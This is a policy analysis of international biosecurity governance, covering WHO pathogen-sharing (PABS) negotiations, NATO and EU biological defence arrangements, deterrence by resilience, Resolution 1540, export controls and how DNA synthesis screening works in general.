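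On 18 January 2021 Tedros told WHO's executive board that at least 49 richer countries had given more than 39 million vaccine doses, while one of the poorest had given 25 doses in total. By mid-September health workers had given 5.7 billion doses worldwide, only about 2 per cent of them in Africa, where more than a sixth of the world's people live. COVAX, a purchasing scheme that WHO helped to run, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. Rich countries had reserved much of the early supply, and India, which was supposed to make many of COVAX's doses, held back exports during its own epidemic that spring.

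Countries also gained little by reporting promptly. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant and reported it within days, and many governments responded by banning flights from the region. Such bans give health ministers a reason to delay reporting the next unusual virus.

In an earlier dispute of the same kind, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments settled the dispute in 2011 with a framework under which manufacturers sign contracts with WHO, promising a share of their products in an influenza pandemic. Supporters of PABS contracts can cite this framework as a precedent, but there has been no influenza pandemic since, so it is still unclear whether companies would deliver.

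### Two models for sharing pathogens

In July 2026 negotiators were considering two proposals, a *federated model* from the Africa Group and a *hybrid model* from the European Union. Buder (2026) compares them in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, written for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. Both would have a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, a set of recognised sequence databases and legally binding contracts. Both would also give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it, so that people could trace where it came from and who had received it.

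Under the federated model, the country or region that found the pathogen keeps control of the material and the raw data. To get the sequence, a company would accept an access agreement with the national or regional node that holds it and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The company would therefore take on its obligations before it saw the data.

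The hybrid model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules. Researchers could get access by several routes, including open databases. The model is easier to join and probably faster, but it is hard to make anyone pay for using a sequence once it is in an open database.

The sharpest dispute is over the contracts. In December 2025, more than 80 developing countries submitted draft standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefits. They also want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their pandemic products to other makers. In September 2026, almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the eighth round of talks asked for standard contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, said that countries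 should not have to negotiate for vaccines in the middle of a pandemic.

The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls this a "transactional approach" and complains that an ideological dispute over the annex is holding up the whole agreement. The EU's own model does include binding contracts. But Buder writes that the EU and other industrialised countries oppose a full set of obligations that applies to every user from the first stage of research, whether or not a product results. They fear that this would slow research, burden small companies and drive users to get their pathogens elsewhere. They would accept minimum terms in the annex, with WHO negotiating individual contracts later. WHO might then have to negotiate during a pandemic, when it would be shortest of time and demand for the companies' products would be highest.

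Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, argues that both sides rely too much on access as a bargaining tool. A company can often obtain the same pathogen from another country, and it may be impossible to prove which sequence went into a vaccine. Love would impose the obligations when a company seeks approval to sell its product, since governments have real power over it at that point. This seems the more practical form of enforcement, but the governments with the most valuable markets would have to use that power on behalf of other countries, and several of them are now resisting firm obligations.

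### Which pathogens, and how soon

Negotiators also have to decide what countries must share. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports on the September round for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests. Delegates were moving towards a definition that combines a list of known pathogens with criteria for judging new ones. The criteria matter most for biological defence, because an engineered virus would not be on the list. When the round ended, delegates had not yet agreed on wording such as "previously unknown or undetected".

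Many countries, especially developed ones, want states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU worries that a government might otherwise not report one because nobody is ill yet. Other countries reply that scientists may discover such a virus in remote wildlife, where it poses no immediate threat, and that a risk assessment should come before notification.

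Some developed countries also want access to pathogens that could cause a regional emergency, but would guarantee products only in a full pandemic. One developing-country delegate told Third World Network that without benefits at the earlier stages "we will not be able to take obligations" to share. This objection is understandable. The Ebola epidemic has killed thousands of people and met WHO's test for an international emergency, yet Congo might get nothing under a promise limited to pandemics.

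### The November session

The World Health Assembly had hoped to adopt the annex in May 2026. Instead it gave negotiators until its May 2027 meeting and told them to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". A special session could have adopted the annex at the end of 2026, but Buder found that few negotiators expected one. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed to heads of government to finish the work.

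The ninth round of talks ran from 2 to 13 November 2026. Its new co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou of France, had helped lead the last stage of talks on the agreement itself. Tedros asked delegates to separate "what is essential and what is desirable". Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and three other states, insisted again that neither access nor benefits could come at the other's expense. In response to the argument that companies can find sequences elsewhere, Pakistan said that this was no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries would share faster when they could see what they received in return.

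Delegates left without a deal, but more rounds will follow in January, February and March. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), an Austrian news report, quotes the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, as seeing considerable progress on both access and benefits. Amprou called the talks remarkably constructive. Participants have an interest in sounding hopeful, but they are now discussing how particular laboratories and contracts would work. If the talks fail, the reporting rules in the health regulations will still apply, and countries will have to arrange the exchange of samples and vaccines case by case, as they did in 2020.

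### What regional bodies can add

Regional bodies may be better placed to do some of this work. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), an African Union agency that began work in 2017, advises governments, trains staff and coordinates responses across borders. In August 2024 it declared mpox a continental emergency one day before WHO declared an international one. It has been blunter than most about the Ebola epidemic, warning in August that the disease was killing about one person every half hour.

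Regional bodies can also buy in bulk. In 2021 an African Union purchasing trust ordered 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, because African governments did not want to depend on COVAX alone. The Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines jointly for countries in the Americas since the late 1970s. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control pools surveillance data and advises governments, while other EU bodies handle emergency stockpiles.

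Small countries also gain influence by working together. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalls in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the pandemic talks, while an African country might send one or two. The 47 members of the Africa Group pooled their expertise and took joint positions. The federated model would go further by letting regional nodes hold the data themselves.

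A regional body can't supply what its whole region lacks. Africa makes only about 1 per cent of the vaccines it uses, and the African Union hopes to reach 60 per cent by 2040. Until then, Africa CDC will need suppliers on other continents, so regional bodies work better as partners in a global system than as replacements for it.

### A health agency without security powers

WHO's critics say it is the wrong organisation to lead the defence against an attack. The health regulations exclude law enforcement and security measures from the "health measures" they govern. WHO must immediately alert the International Atomic Energy Agency to any reported event within that agency's remit, but the BWC has no comparable organisation for WHO to alert. An attacker might also release an agent in several cities at once, or choose one that resists the available drugs, and a health ministry could not stop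 a second release.

Supporters reply that WHO should not try to investigate suspected attacks. Governments admit WHO teams because the teams come to treat disease, and might refuse them if they were also gathering evidence for an accusation. Other institutions can investigate while doctors treat patients. Good public health may also discourage some attackers, because containing an outbreak quickly reduces deaths. This is a fair defence of WHO's role in the response, but it is much weaker on prevention, since better surveillance does not stop anyone from building a weapon and would hardly deter someone who mainly wants to cause panic.

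WHO also can't compel governments to follow the health regulations, and the Pandemic Agreement expressly denies it any authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Its defenders note that governments would never have accepted the rules if WHO could enforce them, and that outbreaks are harder to conceal when WHO can use unofficial reports. They would rather reward governments for reporting outbreaks, as the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system is supposed to do. That approach is reasonable for a poor country that fears losing trade, but it would not persuade a government hiding an accident at a secret weapons laboratory, because no share of vaccines would make up for the admission.

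### Without the United States

The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. It had been WHO's largest donor, giving about $1.28 billion for 2022 and 2023. Members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. WHO also lost the formal participation of a country with some of the world's best disease laboratories and many of its leading vaccine companies.

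Supporters answer that almost every other country remains a member, and that outbreaks in those countries still threaten Americans. The PABS contracts could even bind American companies, because a firm could sign with WHO whether or not its government is a member. But a firm would have reason to sign only if it needed something it couldn't get elsewhere. Open databases would reduce that need, as would the bilateral health deals Washington has sought with African governments, which include provisions on sharing pathogens. The American withdrawal therefore strengthens the Africa Group's case for controlled access but also makes that control harder to achieve.

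### The risk in sharing sequences

A system for rapidly exchanging dangerous pathogens has its own risks. Samples can escape or go missing in transit, and published sequences are dual use. In *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model*, Muhoozi (2026) reports that legal experts warn that anonymous access to sequences under a hybrid model would make users hard to trace, raising biosafety and biosecurity concerns as well as the problem of unpaid benefits.

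Open sharing also saves time during an outbreak. Chinese scientists made the genome of the COVID-19 virus public in January 2020, and within days Moderna and American government researchers had settled the design of their vaccine. A long approval process for each user would have delayed that work. It also might not stop an attacker who has a sample of the pathogen, since they might not need the database.

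Negotiators could reduce the risk without closing the databases by requiring users to register under their own names and accept terms on passing data to others. The permanent identifiers in both models would also help to show where material had gone. Both models already require a binding agreement on biosafety and onward transfer before a laboratory sends a physical sample abroad. Registration would not stop a determined person with a false identity or a friend in a laboratory, so DNA suppliers would still need to screen their orders. The PABS talks are not designed to settle whether developers should train AI models on such data.

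## The case for defence alliances and coalitions

A third group would give the leading role to countries that already plan, train and spend together on defence. Members of NATO and the European Union share intelligence, have commanders and budgets in place, and broadly agree on who might attack them. They can buy vaccines jointly or send a laboratory to a neighbour without the consent of Russia or Iran, either of which can delay negotiations in Geneva for months. Most people in this group would keep the BWC and WHO, but they doubt that either could protect anyone from a government that had decided to cheat.

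NATO's members took much the same position when they rewrote their policy on weapons of mass destruction after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their *Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Defence Policy* (2022) concludes that they increasingly cannot assume international norms and institutions will keep them safe. They also promise to support the BWC, the WHO and the UNSGM, and treat their own defences as insurance in case those fail.

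### Deterrence by denial

Governments can discourage an attack in two ways. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens the attacker with retaliation. *Deterrence by denial* makes the attack unlikely to achieve its purpose, so a rational attacker has little reason to try. Nuclear strategy relies mostly on punishment, because defenders can do little to limit the damage once missiles arrive. A contagious disease takes days or weeks to spread, which gives defenders time to limit the damage.

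A government might spread disease before a war to disrupt an enemy's mobilisation. Early detection reduces what the attacker can gain. If infections double every four days, a week's extra warning lets doctors respond when the outbreak is less than a third as large. Masks, tests and drugs then keep more soldiers and dockworkers at their jobs. Attribution adds the risk of retaliation, so in practice smaller gains and the threat of punishment work together to deter an attack.

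This reasoning has become popular among defence analysts. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports on a study by RAND, an American research organisation, that lists nine measures against AI-enabled attacks and counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. *Beyond nuclear deterrence* (Siegmann) makes a similar case for Europe. It argues that many non-nuclear threats lack the clear red lines that nuclear deterrence needs, so states should build resilience together with private companies.

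Another advantage of deterrence by denial is that most of its measures also help in a natural epidemic. WHO's supporters make the same argument for their own approach. But defence planners also want adversaries to know about the preparations, because a stockpile can't deter an attacker who doesn't know it exists. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats* accordingly lists strategic signalling alongside biodefence and resilience.

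How well deterrence works depends on the attacker. A state's military planners can work out that an attack would fail, but a group that wants to kill as many people as possible may try anyway. In *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, Sherwood-Randall, who was President Biden's homeland security adviser, told Goldsmith that lone attackers are harder to deter than states. This is one reason she thinks it so important to prepare the response.

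*Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* describes genetically engineered weapons as nearly impossible to deter, because they could vary so much and would be so hard to detect or trace. This is a strong objection to deterrence by punishment but a weaker one to deterrence by denial, since a hospital can isolate patients without knowing who made them ill. A disease that spread widely before causing symptoms would be a problem for both.

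### The Belfer Center's plan

*Deterrence by Resilience*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in August 2026, is the fullest statement of this view. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think that denial and punishment are "increasingly insufficient" now that more people can obtain dangerous capabilities. They propose instead to reduce an adversary's confidence that an attack would succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage. This looks much like denial over a longer period, except that it includes recovery, so that even an attack that kills many people would not cripple the country for long.

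Their programme runs from prevention to recovery. For prevention, they want binding safety tests for the most capable AI models, compulsory screening of DNA orders and tighter access to the riskiest biological data. Companies that comply would get tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits.

For detection, they propose a nationwide monitoring network that would sequence all the genetic material it collected instead of testing only for listed pathogens. A trust fund would pay for the network over several years and release emergency money automatically. The fund would correct the American practice of waiting until an epidemic has begun to pay for surveillance.

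One proposal for attribution would turn FELIX, a US intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering in organisms, into a permanent service. The service would have a reference library of such signs from laboratories known to work with dangerous pathogens, and tools for recognising agents designed mostly by AI. Health, agriculture, intelligence and police agencies would share the results.

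The readiness proposal borrows from the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines commit aircraft to the Pentagon for emergencies in return for government business. Biotechnology companies would similarly commit design teams, computing power and factories. Large hospitals would keep clinical trial staff and contracts in place, so doctors could start testing a drug without weeks of negotiation. For long-term resilience, a public-private National Institute for Bioresilience would develop biological AI and countermeasures, while industrial policy would reduce dependence on Chinese drug ingredients.

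Sherwood-Randall told Goldsmith that the plan needs new legislation from Congress, perhaps in several bills, and that its parts would deter an adversary only in combination. A partial programme would still save lives, since a monitoring network is useful without an attribution laboratory, but by her account it would not change an adversary's calculations. Goldsmith doubted that Congress would act without strong presidential leadership, and did not expect it from the current administration. Sherwood-Randall agreed that the obstacles were real.

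It is also mainly an American plan. Its international proposals include a network of senior biosecurity leaders, common standards for DNA screening and disease surveillance, help for other countries' health systems, supply chains shared with friendly states, and talks with China on reducing risk. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore explain more fully why an alliance might deter a biological attack than how it would do so.

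### What NATO could send

Under NATO's 2022 policy, members promise to maintain military defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards and to make their civilian societies able to withstand them. They expect both to have a "profound deterrent effect" by reducing the advantage an enemy hoped to gain. However, the policy makes military preparation a "fundamentally national responsibility" and acknowledges shortfalls that only national spending can fill.

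NATO's main specialised force is a multinational task force, created in 2003, with a battalion and a team of advisers. According to the alliance's *Combined Joint Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Defence Task Force*, one country leads it for a year at a time, and eight to ten countries usually take part, with their soldiers on standby at their home bases. The force can take samples, identify agents in mobile laboratories and decontaminate people and equipment. NATO's top commander in Europe has authority over it, but the North Atlantic Council, in which every member has a veto, must approve any help to civilian authorities.

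Its components take two to 30 days to deploy. In 30 days, infections that doubled every four days would increase about 180-fold. A decontamination platoon is also more useful after a chemical spill or an anthrax release than in an epidemic, when people infect one another and the country mainly needs hospital staff, drugs and vaccines. The laboratories could still help a small member identify an unfamiliar agent and preserve evidence, especially if they arrived in the first few days.

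The task force's record so far is modest. It helped plan security for the 2004 Athens Olympics and two NATO summits, and some of its national units disinfected hospitals, airports and ambulances in 2020. NATO first activated it for deterrence and defence in March 2022, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and rhetoric about unconventional weapons. An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the units were going on higher alert but not deploying. The U.S. Army's *A Future of Rapidly Deployable NATO CBRN Forces* identifies a shortage of specialised response forces in critical regions, which weakens deterrence.

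NATO also offers expertise. NATO's *Weapons of mass destruction (WMD)* describes a centre in Vyškov, in the Czech Republic, sponsored by 13 countries, where specialists can advise commanders at any hour. European Security & Defence's *CBRN Defence in Europe* (2024) describes the centre's training courses and its modelling and simulation work. A separate disaster centre matches requests for civilian help with offers, and during COVID-19 it mostly arranged transport and supplies. The JCBRN Defence COE's *NATO-EU Cooperation*, a study of how the two organisations would handle a mass-casualty incident, points to non-binding guidelines on civil-military cooperation that members agreed in 2019.

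### Would an epidemic count as an armed attack?

Article 4 is one of two articles in NATO's founding treaty that could apply to an outbreak. Members consult under it whenever any of them believes that its territory, independence or security is threatened. A member could request consultation without proving who caused the outbreak, or even that anyone did. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* lists nine uses of the article up to September 2025, which concerned wars, terrorism, drones and aircraft, but not disease. Consultation may lead to practical help if members approve it by consensus. In November 2012, for example, Turkey asked for Patriot missiles and NATO agreed to deploy them.

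According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, Article 5, the alliance's mutual-defence clause, applies when a member has suffered an armed attack and requests or accepts collective help. The treaty doesn't define an armed attack, and members judge each case. They have agreed that serious cyber and other hybrid attacks may qualify, so a foreign state's deliberate release of a pathogen very probably could too. Purely domestic terrorism does not qualify. The obligation mainly covers the North Atlantic area north of the Tropic of Cancer.

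NATO has used Article 5 only once, after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Its council met less than 24 hours after the attacks and agreed that the article would apply if investigators found that they were directed from abroad. It confirmed this on 2 October, after hearing the evidence. Two days later the allies agreed on eight measures, including more intelligence-sharing, access to ports and airfields, and the possible use of surveillance aircraft.

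The anthrax letters sent days after September 11 show that the decision to invoke Article 5 could be much harder after a biological attack. The FBI investigated for seven years before blaming an American scientist, which made the letters a domestic crime outside Article 5. Three weeks of investigation had been enough to attribute the hijackings. An alliance that waited for similar certainty about the source of a pathogen might not act before the epidemic ended. The allies could instead make a conditional decision, as they did in 2001, and begin helping at once, which is probably the best use of that precedent.

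In NATO, attribution remains up to each member, and the alliance's role is to provide a place to share information and compare conclusions. Some allies may be convinced by intelligence that others have not seen. CEPA's *NATO’s Response to Aggression* points out that any of the 32 members can veto a decision to invoke Article 5, and that a member could vote for it and then offer only words of support. The Belfer Center's *NATO’s Article 5 Explained* adds that an enemy could exploit the delay in reaching a decision.

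These criticisms undermine the claim that alliances escape the problem of consensus. NATO needs agreement from fewer governments than the BWC does, and those governments have more in common, but the decision must still be unanimous. However, a veto has narrower effects in NATO than under the BWC. Article 5 obliges each ally to take the action "it deems necessary", and allies can also act separately or in smaller groups. One reluctant member could stop the task force from deploying under NATO's authority, but its neighbours could still send their own laboratories.

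Allies would decide separately whether to retaliate. In the 2022 policy, they say they are prepared to act against the source of an attack that uses weapons of mass destruction, but do not promise any particular response. This ambiguity may worry an attacker more than a published list of penalties would, but it also means a government under attack cannot know in advance what its allies will do.

### European reserves and the Global Partnership

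The EU has more civilian tools than NATO. It has two clauses on mutual help, a health emergency authority called HERA and a shared reserve of equipment called rescEU. The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, a coalition led by the G7, works mostly on prevention outside its members' borders.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | What it can deliver | Use |
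|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU mutual-assistance clause | Armed aggression on a member's territory | The victim asks; every other member chooses its own contribution | Military or civilian aid | France used it after the Paris attacks of November 2015 |
| EU solidarity clause | Terrorist attack, or a natural or man-made disaster | The victim asks; the Council of the EU coordinates | Civil protection, medical, police and military help | No member used it during COVID-19 |
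| HERA | None for routine work; an EU-wide health emergency for extra powers | The European Commission runs it; the Council activates the extra powers | Joint purchases, stockpiles, reserved vaccine factories | Bought mpox vaccine in 2022 |
| rescEU | A request that national resources cannot meet | The Commission, together with the country hosting the equipment | Medical supplies, detection and decontamination equipment | Masks in 2020, iodine tablets for Ukraine in 2022 |
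| Global Partnership | None; it works continuously | Each member chooses and funds its projects | Secure laboratories, training, disease surveillance | Projects since 2002 |

The solidarity clause is the better designed of the two for an outbreak of unknown origin, because a government can invoke it for either a terrorist attack or a natural disaster and so does not have to establish the cause first. But it must judge that the crisis clearly exceeds its own capacity and the help already available through the EU. That may explain why nobody used the clause in 2020, when every member was short of the same things.

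The EU's mutual-assistance clause applies only in cases of armed aggression and gives EU institutions no formal part in the decision. France used it to ask other members for help with military operations abroad, and negotiated with each of them separately. The clause matters most to EU countries outside NATO, such as Cyprus and Ireland. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus praised for fighting to strengthen EU defence* (2026) reports that in June officials were preparing a playbook for it. By October, the discussions had stalled and the Cypriot president was asking the Commission to restart them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides demands that EU resume talks on mutual defence clause* (2026).

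HERA and rescEU could probably do more than either clause in the first weeks of an epidemic, because they can act without a finding that anyone has attacked and can hold supplies in advance. The EU opened a rescEU reserve for CBRN emergencies in Finland in 2023. HERA pays vaccine makers to keep production lines ready, a European counterpart to the industrial reserve in the Belfer plan. But neither can deter an attack by threatening retaliation, and a reserve large enough for one country may be far too small if all 27 member states ask at once.

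NATO and the EU could complement each other, since NATO has soldiers and military intelligence while the EU buys medicines and makes law. Euronews' *EU hybrid response must work ‘hand in hand’ with NATO, ministers say* (2026) shows that ministers were still working on that cooperation in September. The two organisations would have to agree before an attack which of them leads, because many of the same national laboratories and military doctors serve both.

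The G8 founded the Global Partnership in 2002, largely to secure and destroy Soviet-era weapons, and Russia was a member and the main recipient. Russia has been outside the partnership since the other members suspended it from the G8 in 2014. The partnership now has about 30 members and pays for biological security projects in many other countries, including a joint initiative in Africa. Because its members match donors with projects, one government's refusal seldom stops the others, but the partnership also can't order anyone to contribute in a crisis.

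### When the largest ally cuts its staff

All of these arrangements depend on national governments for their capacity, and NATO depends on the United States more than on any other member. At the end of President Biden's term, about 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, coordinating federal agencies and advising senior officials. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, reports that the Trump administration cut the team and that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

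The administration also closed the White House pandemic office and the National Security Council's health security unit, and broke up parts of the intelligence and homeland security offices that dealt with biological threats. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, which are among the fastest vaccines to make against a new virus. Allies that had expected American analysis or vaccines in an emergency had good reason to reconsider relying on them.

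Rebuilding began in the spring of 2026, when the pandemic office reopened after Ebola broke out in Congo. Outside experts told the Washington Post that reopening the office was not enough. In August, the White House told senior officials in several agencies to study how to counter biological threats that AI makes possible, according to a press report cited by the German Marshall Fund. Its cybersecurity office and a senior health official were to take part in a new initiative. AI companies have filled some of the gap. OpenAI has briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks and offers the government a special model for biodefence.

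In March the National Defense University released *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), sponsored by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The report considers threats to allies as well as to the United States. A Pentagon news release, DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, presents the work as preparation for an update of the department's Biodefense Posture Review. Robert Kadlec, the official in charge, said the aim was to ensure the country is never open to biological blackmail.

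Many experts at a workshop in April thought the United States was more vulnerable to biological threats than ever before, according to a summary by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. This seriously weakens the case for alliances, which rests mainly on their having people and equipment ready. One member's president can remove much of that capacity in a few months without consulting the other members, and an experienced staff takes longer to build than a strategy document takes to write.

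The EU's defence commissioner told Cyprus Mail in June that Europe must be prepared to replace military capabilities that the United States now provides. For biological defence, European governments would need more of their own intelligence analysts, reference laboratories and vaccine factories. Developing this capacity would take years, but it would leave an attacker with less to gain from a dispute between Washington and its allies.

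### When defence looks like preparation for attack

Biological defence can alarm the governments it is meant to deter, because much of the research is dual use and a rival cannot easily tell whether its purpose is protective. The rival may respond by expanding its own programme, which then alarms the first country. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*.

This risk has precedents. Some Soviet officials never believed that President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme, and this helped to justify a huge Soviet one. In September 2001, the New York Times revealed that American agencies had carried out secret biodefence projects, including one that built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials insisted that they were studying a threat. Several arms-control experts thought the bomblet project breached the BWC or came close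 to doing so, because the treaty's exception for protective work covers biological agents but not munitions. The American government had not mentioned the projects in its annual declarations.

Russia's current complaints are about laboratories in former Soviet countries, especially Ukraine and Georgia. In the 1990s the Pentagon began helping such countries secure pathogen collections and employ former weapons scientists, and it later paid for new laboratories and disease surveillance. Russia calls this work a cover for military biology, and has raised the accusation under the Biological Weapons Convention and at the UN Security Council. NATO regards the accusation as disinformation, and in 2022 feared that Russia was preparing a pretext for using biological weapons itself.

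NATO states that none of its members has a biological weapons programme. In March 2022 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Nobody has produced convincing evidence for Russia's claims that one existed there, but those who reject the claims are largely asking other governments to trust the accused states.

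Supporters of alliances reply that openness can reduce suspicion. In 2018, Georgia invited foreign experts to inspect its American-funded laboratory near Tbilisi. Specialists from 17 countries found nothing inconsistent with peaceful work, while Russia declined to attend. The visit did not end the Russian campaign, and no visit is likely to, but it gave undecided governments, which have votes in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), better evidence than a denial from Washington.

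Allies could be more open about their biodefence work at little cost. They could declare all their projects, publish most of the results and invite experts from outside the alliance to visit their own laboratories and those of poorer partners. Civilian ministries could also fund public health work abroad, since a disease laboratory funded by the Pentagon is an easy target for propaganda. But a full account of a country's defences would reveal their weaknesses to an attacker. Deterrence by denial therefore requires a difficult compromise, in which allies disclose enough about their defences to discourage an attack without making them easier to defeat.

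### The seven-eighths outside

NATO's members have about a billion people, roughly an eighth of the world's population, so an outbreak is more likely to begin outside the alliance. Borders do little to keep out a virus that travellers carry before they feel ill. Several of NATO's richest members had very high death tolls from COVID-19. Better hospitals and stockpiles in Europe would not have helped anyone detect the first cases in Wuhan.

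An alliance might also make matters worse for countries outside it. In a shortage, HERA would buy for EU members, and the Belfer plan's industrial reserve would serve American needs first. Poor countries resent that rich ones bought most of the early supply of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. A vaccine developed quickly by a few states could benefit the whole world, but only if those states had agreed beforehand to share it. Coalitions that restrict exports of sensitive equipment cause similar resentment among the countries they exclude.

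The usual reply is that a sensible alliance helps non-members out of self-interest. Sherwood-Randall told Goldsmith that the United States has a "naked self-interest" in other countries doing better, since diseases that start abroad can quickly reach Americans. NATO trains partner countries and supports joint research with them, and its 2022 policy cites the Global Partnership as a good example of this work. In 2024, HERA and the manufacturer Bavarian Nordic offered Africa about 215,000 doses of mpox vaccine. This was useful, but African health officials wanted about 10 million.

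Such help is worth expanding whatever the outcome of the PABS talks in Geneva. But the donors choose the projects and can stop paying for them, as the African governments demanding binding contracts in those talks know. A country given a laboratory still has no vote in NATO or the EU and no guarantee of vaccines. If it discovers a new virus, the alliance will want a sample within days, and the country may reasonably ask what it will get in return.

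## The case for national laws held to common standards

Treaties and alliances depend on national law to bind private individuals, because only a national government can license a laboratory, inspect it and imprison someone who breaks the rules. Many lawyers and biosecurity specialists conclude that national governments should enforce the rules, while international bodies set common standards and help poorer countries meet them.

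This approach is best suited to threats from individuals and small groups. It can also start without new negotiation, because the UN Security Council created the basic obligation more than twenty years ago.

### What Resolution 1540 obliges states to do

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, mainly out of fear that terrorists would get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons through smuggling networks. *Biosafety and biosecurity as essential pillars of international health security* explains that the resolution binds all UN members, regardless of which treaties they have joined. A government that never joined the BWC therefore has to control biological materials.

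The resolution is about non-state actors, which it defines as people or organisations "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", according to *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety*. Governments must not help these actors get weapons, and must make it a crime to manufacture, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use such weapons, or to assist or pay someone else to do so.

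Governments also have to control the ingredients. *Complementarity of International Instruments in the Field of Biosecurity* lists four kinds of control: accounting for dangerous items and keeping them secure, protecting them physically, policing borders against trafficking, and regulating exports and goods in transit. For a veterinary laboratory that stores anthrax, this might mean a licence, an inventory of strains, locked freezers and a permit for every sample sent abroad.

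The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" measures without defining either word. This lets countries with very different legal systems comply in their own way, but also makes it hard to show that any of them has failed to comply.

A committee of the Council's fifteen members reviews progress, with the help of a small group of experts. Governments report on their laws, and the experts use these reports and other official information to fill in a standard table with several hundred entries for each country. The committee also connects governments that want help with those offering it. It decides by consensus, visits countries only by invitation and can't punish anyone.

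Nearly every state has submitted at least one report, though some are many years old. The committee's reviews have found gradual progress, with larger gaps for biological materials than for nuclear or chemical ones. This is unsurprising, since nuclear and chemical inspectors require governments to keep records and no biological inspectorate does. The tables mostly record what the law says, so a country can look better in them than it is in practice.

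Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, finds that most countries have no biosecurity framework and that the existing ones rarely mention synthetic DNA. Berman argues that Resolution 1540, like the BWC, already covers synthetic DNA. Governments could confirm this in a joint statement at a BWC review conference, without renegotiating either text. That would remove an excuse for inaction, but it would not provide inspectors to health ministries that have none.

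### The Australia Group's export lists

Governments have coordinated export controls without a treaty since 1985, when Australia called together a group of chemical-exporting countries, now known as the Australia Group. Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran at the time and had bought some of the ingredients from ordinary Western companies. The group later added biological items to its control lists, which now cover human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, some genetic material, and equipment such as fermenters above a certain size.

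Exporters can still sell a listed item, but they need a licence. Officials ask who the buyer is, what the item is for and whether it might end up somewhere else. If one member refuses a licence, it informs the others, and they agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

Some importing countries object that a club of suppliers writes the lists and that buyers have nowhere to appeal when a refusal harms their legitimate industry. This is the source of the dispute in Geneva over transfers. India criticized such clubs for many years but joined the Australia Group in 2018. Membership gave India a say in the rules, but the group is unlikely to offer Iran the same.

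The lists have technical limits too. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, note that export controls have historically relied on lists of products and agents and do not fit the process of making DNA to order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes export controls and DNA synthesis rules as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but finds that governments lack the awareness and enforcement capacity to keep up as the technical barriers fall.

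### How a supplier screens an order

Synthesis screening began as a private precaution. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Private organisations developed screening software over the next few years, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2006 a Guardian journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address. The US government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary.

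When an order arrives, software compares the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins. A matching sequence is called a *sequence of concern* if it could contribute to serious harm. Many matches are harmless, since dangerous microbes share much of their DNA with benign relatives. The 2024 American rules let suppliers exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

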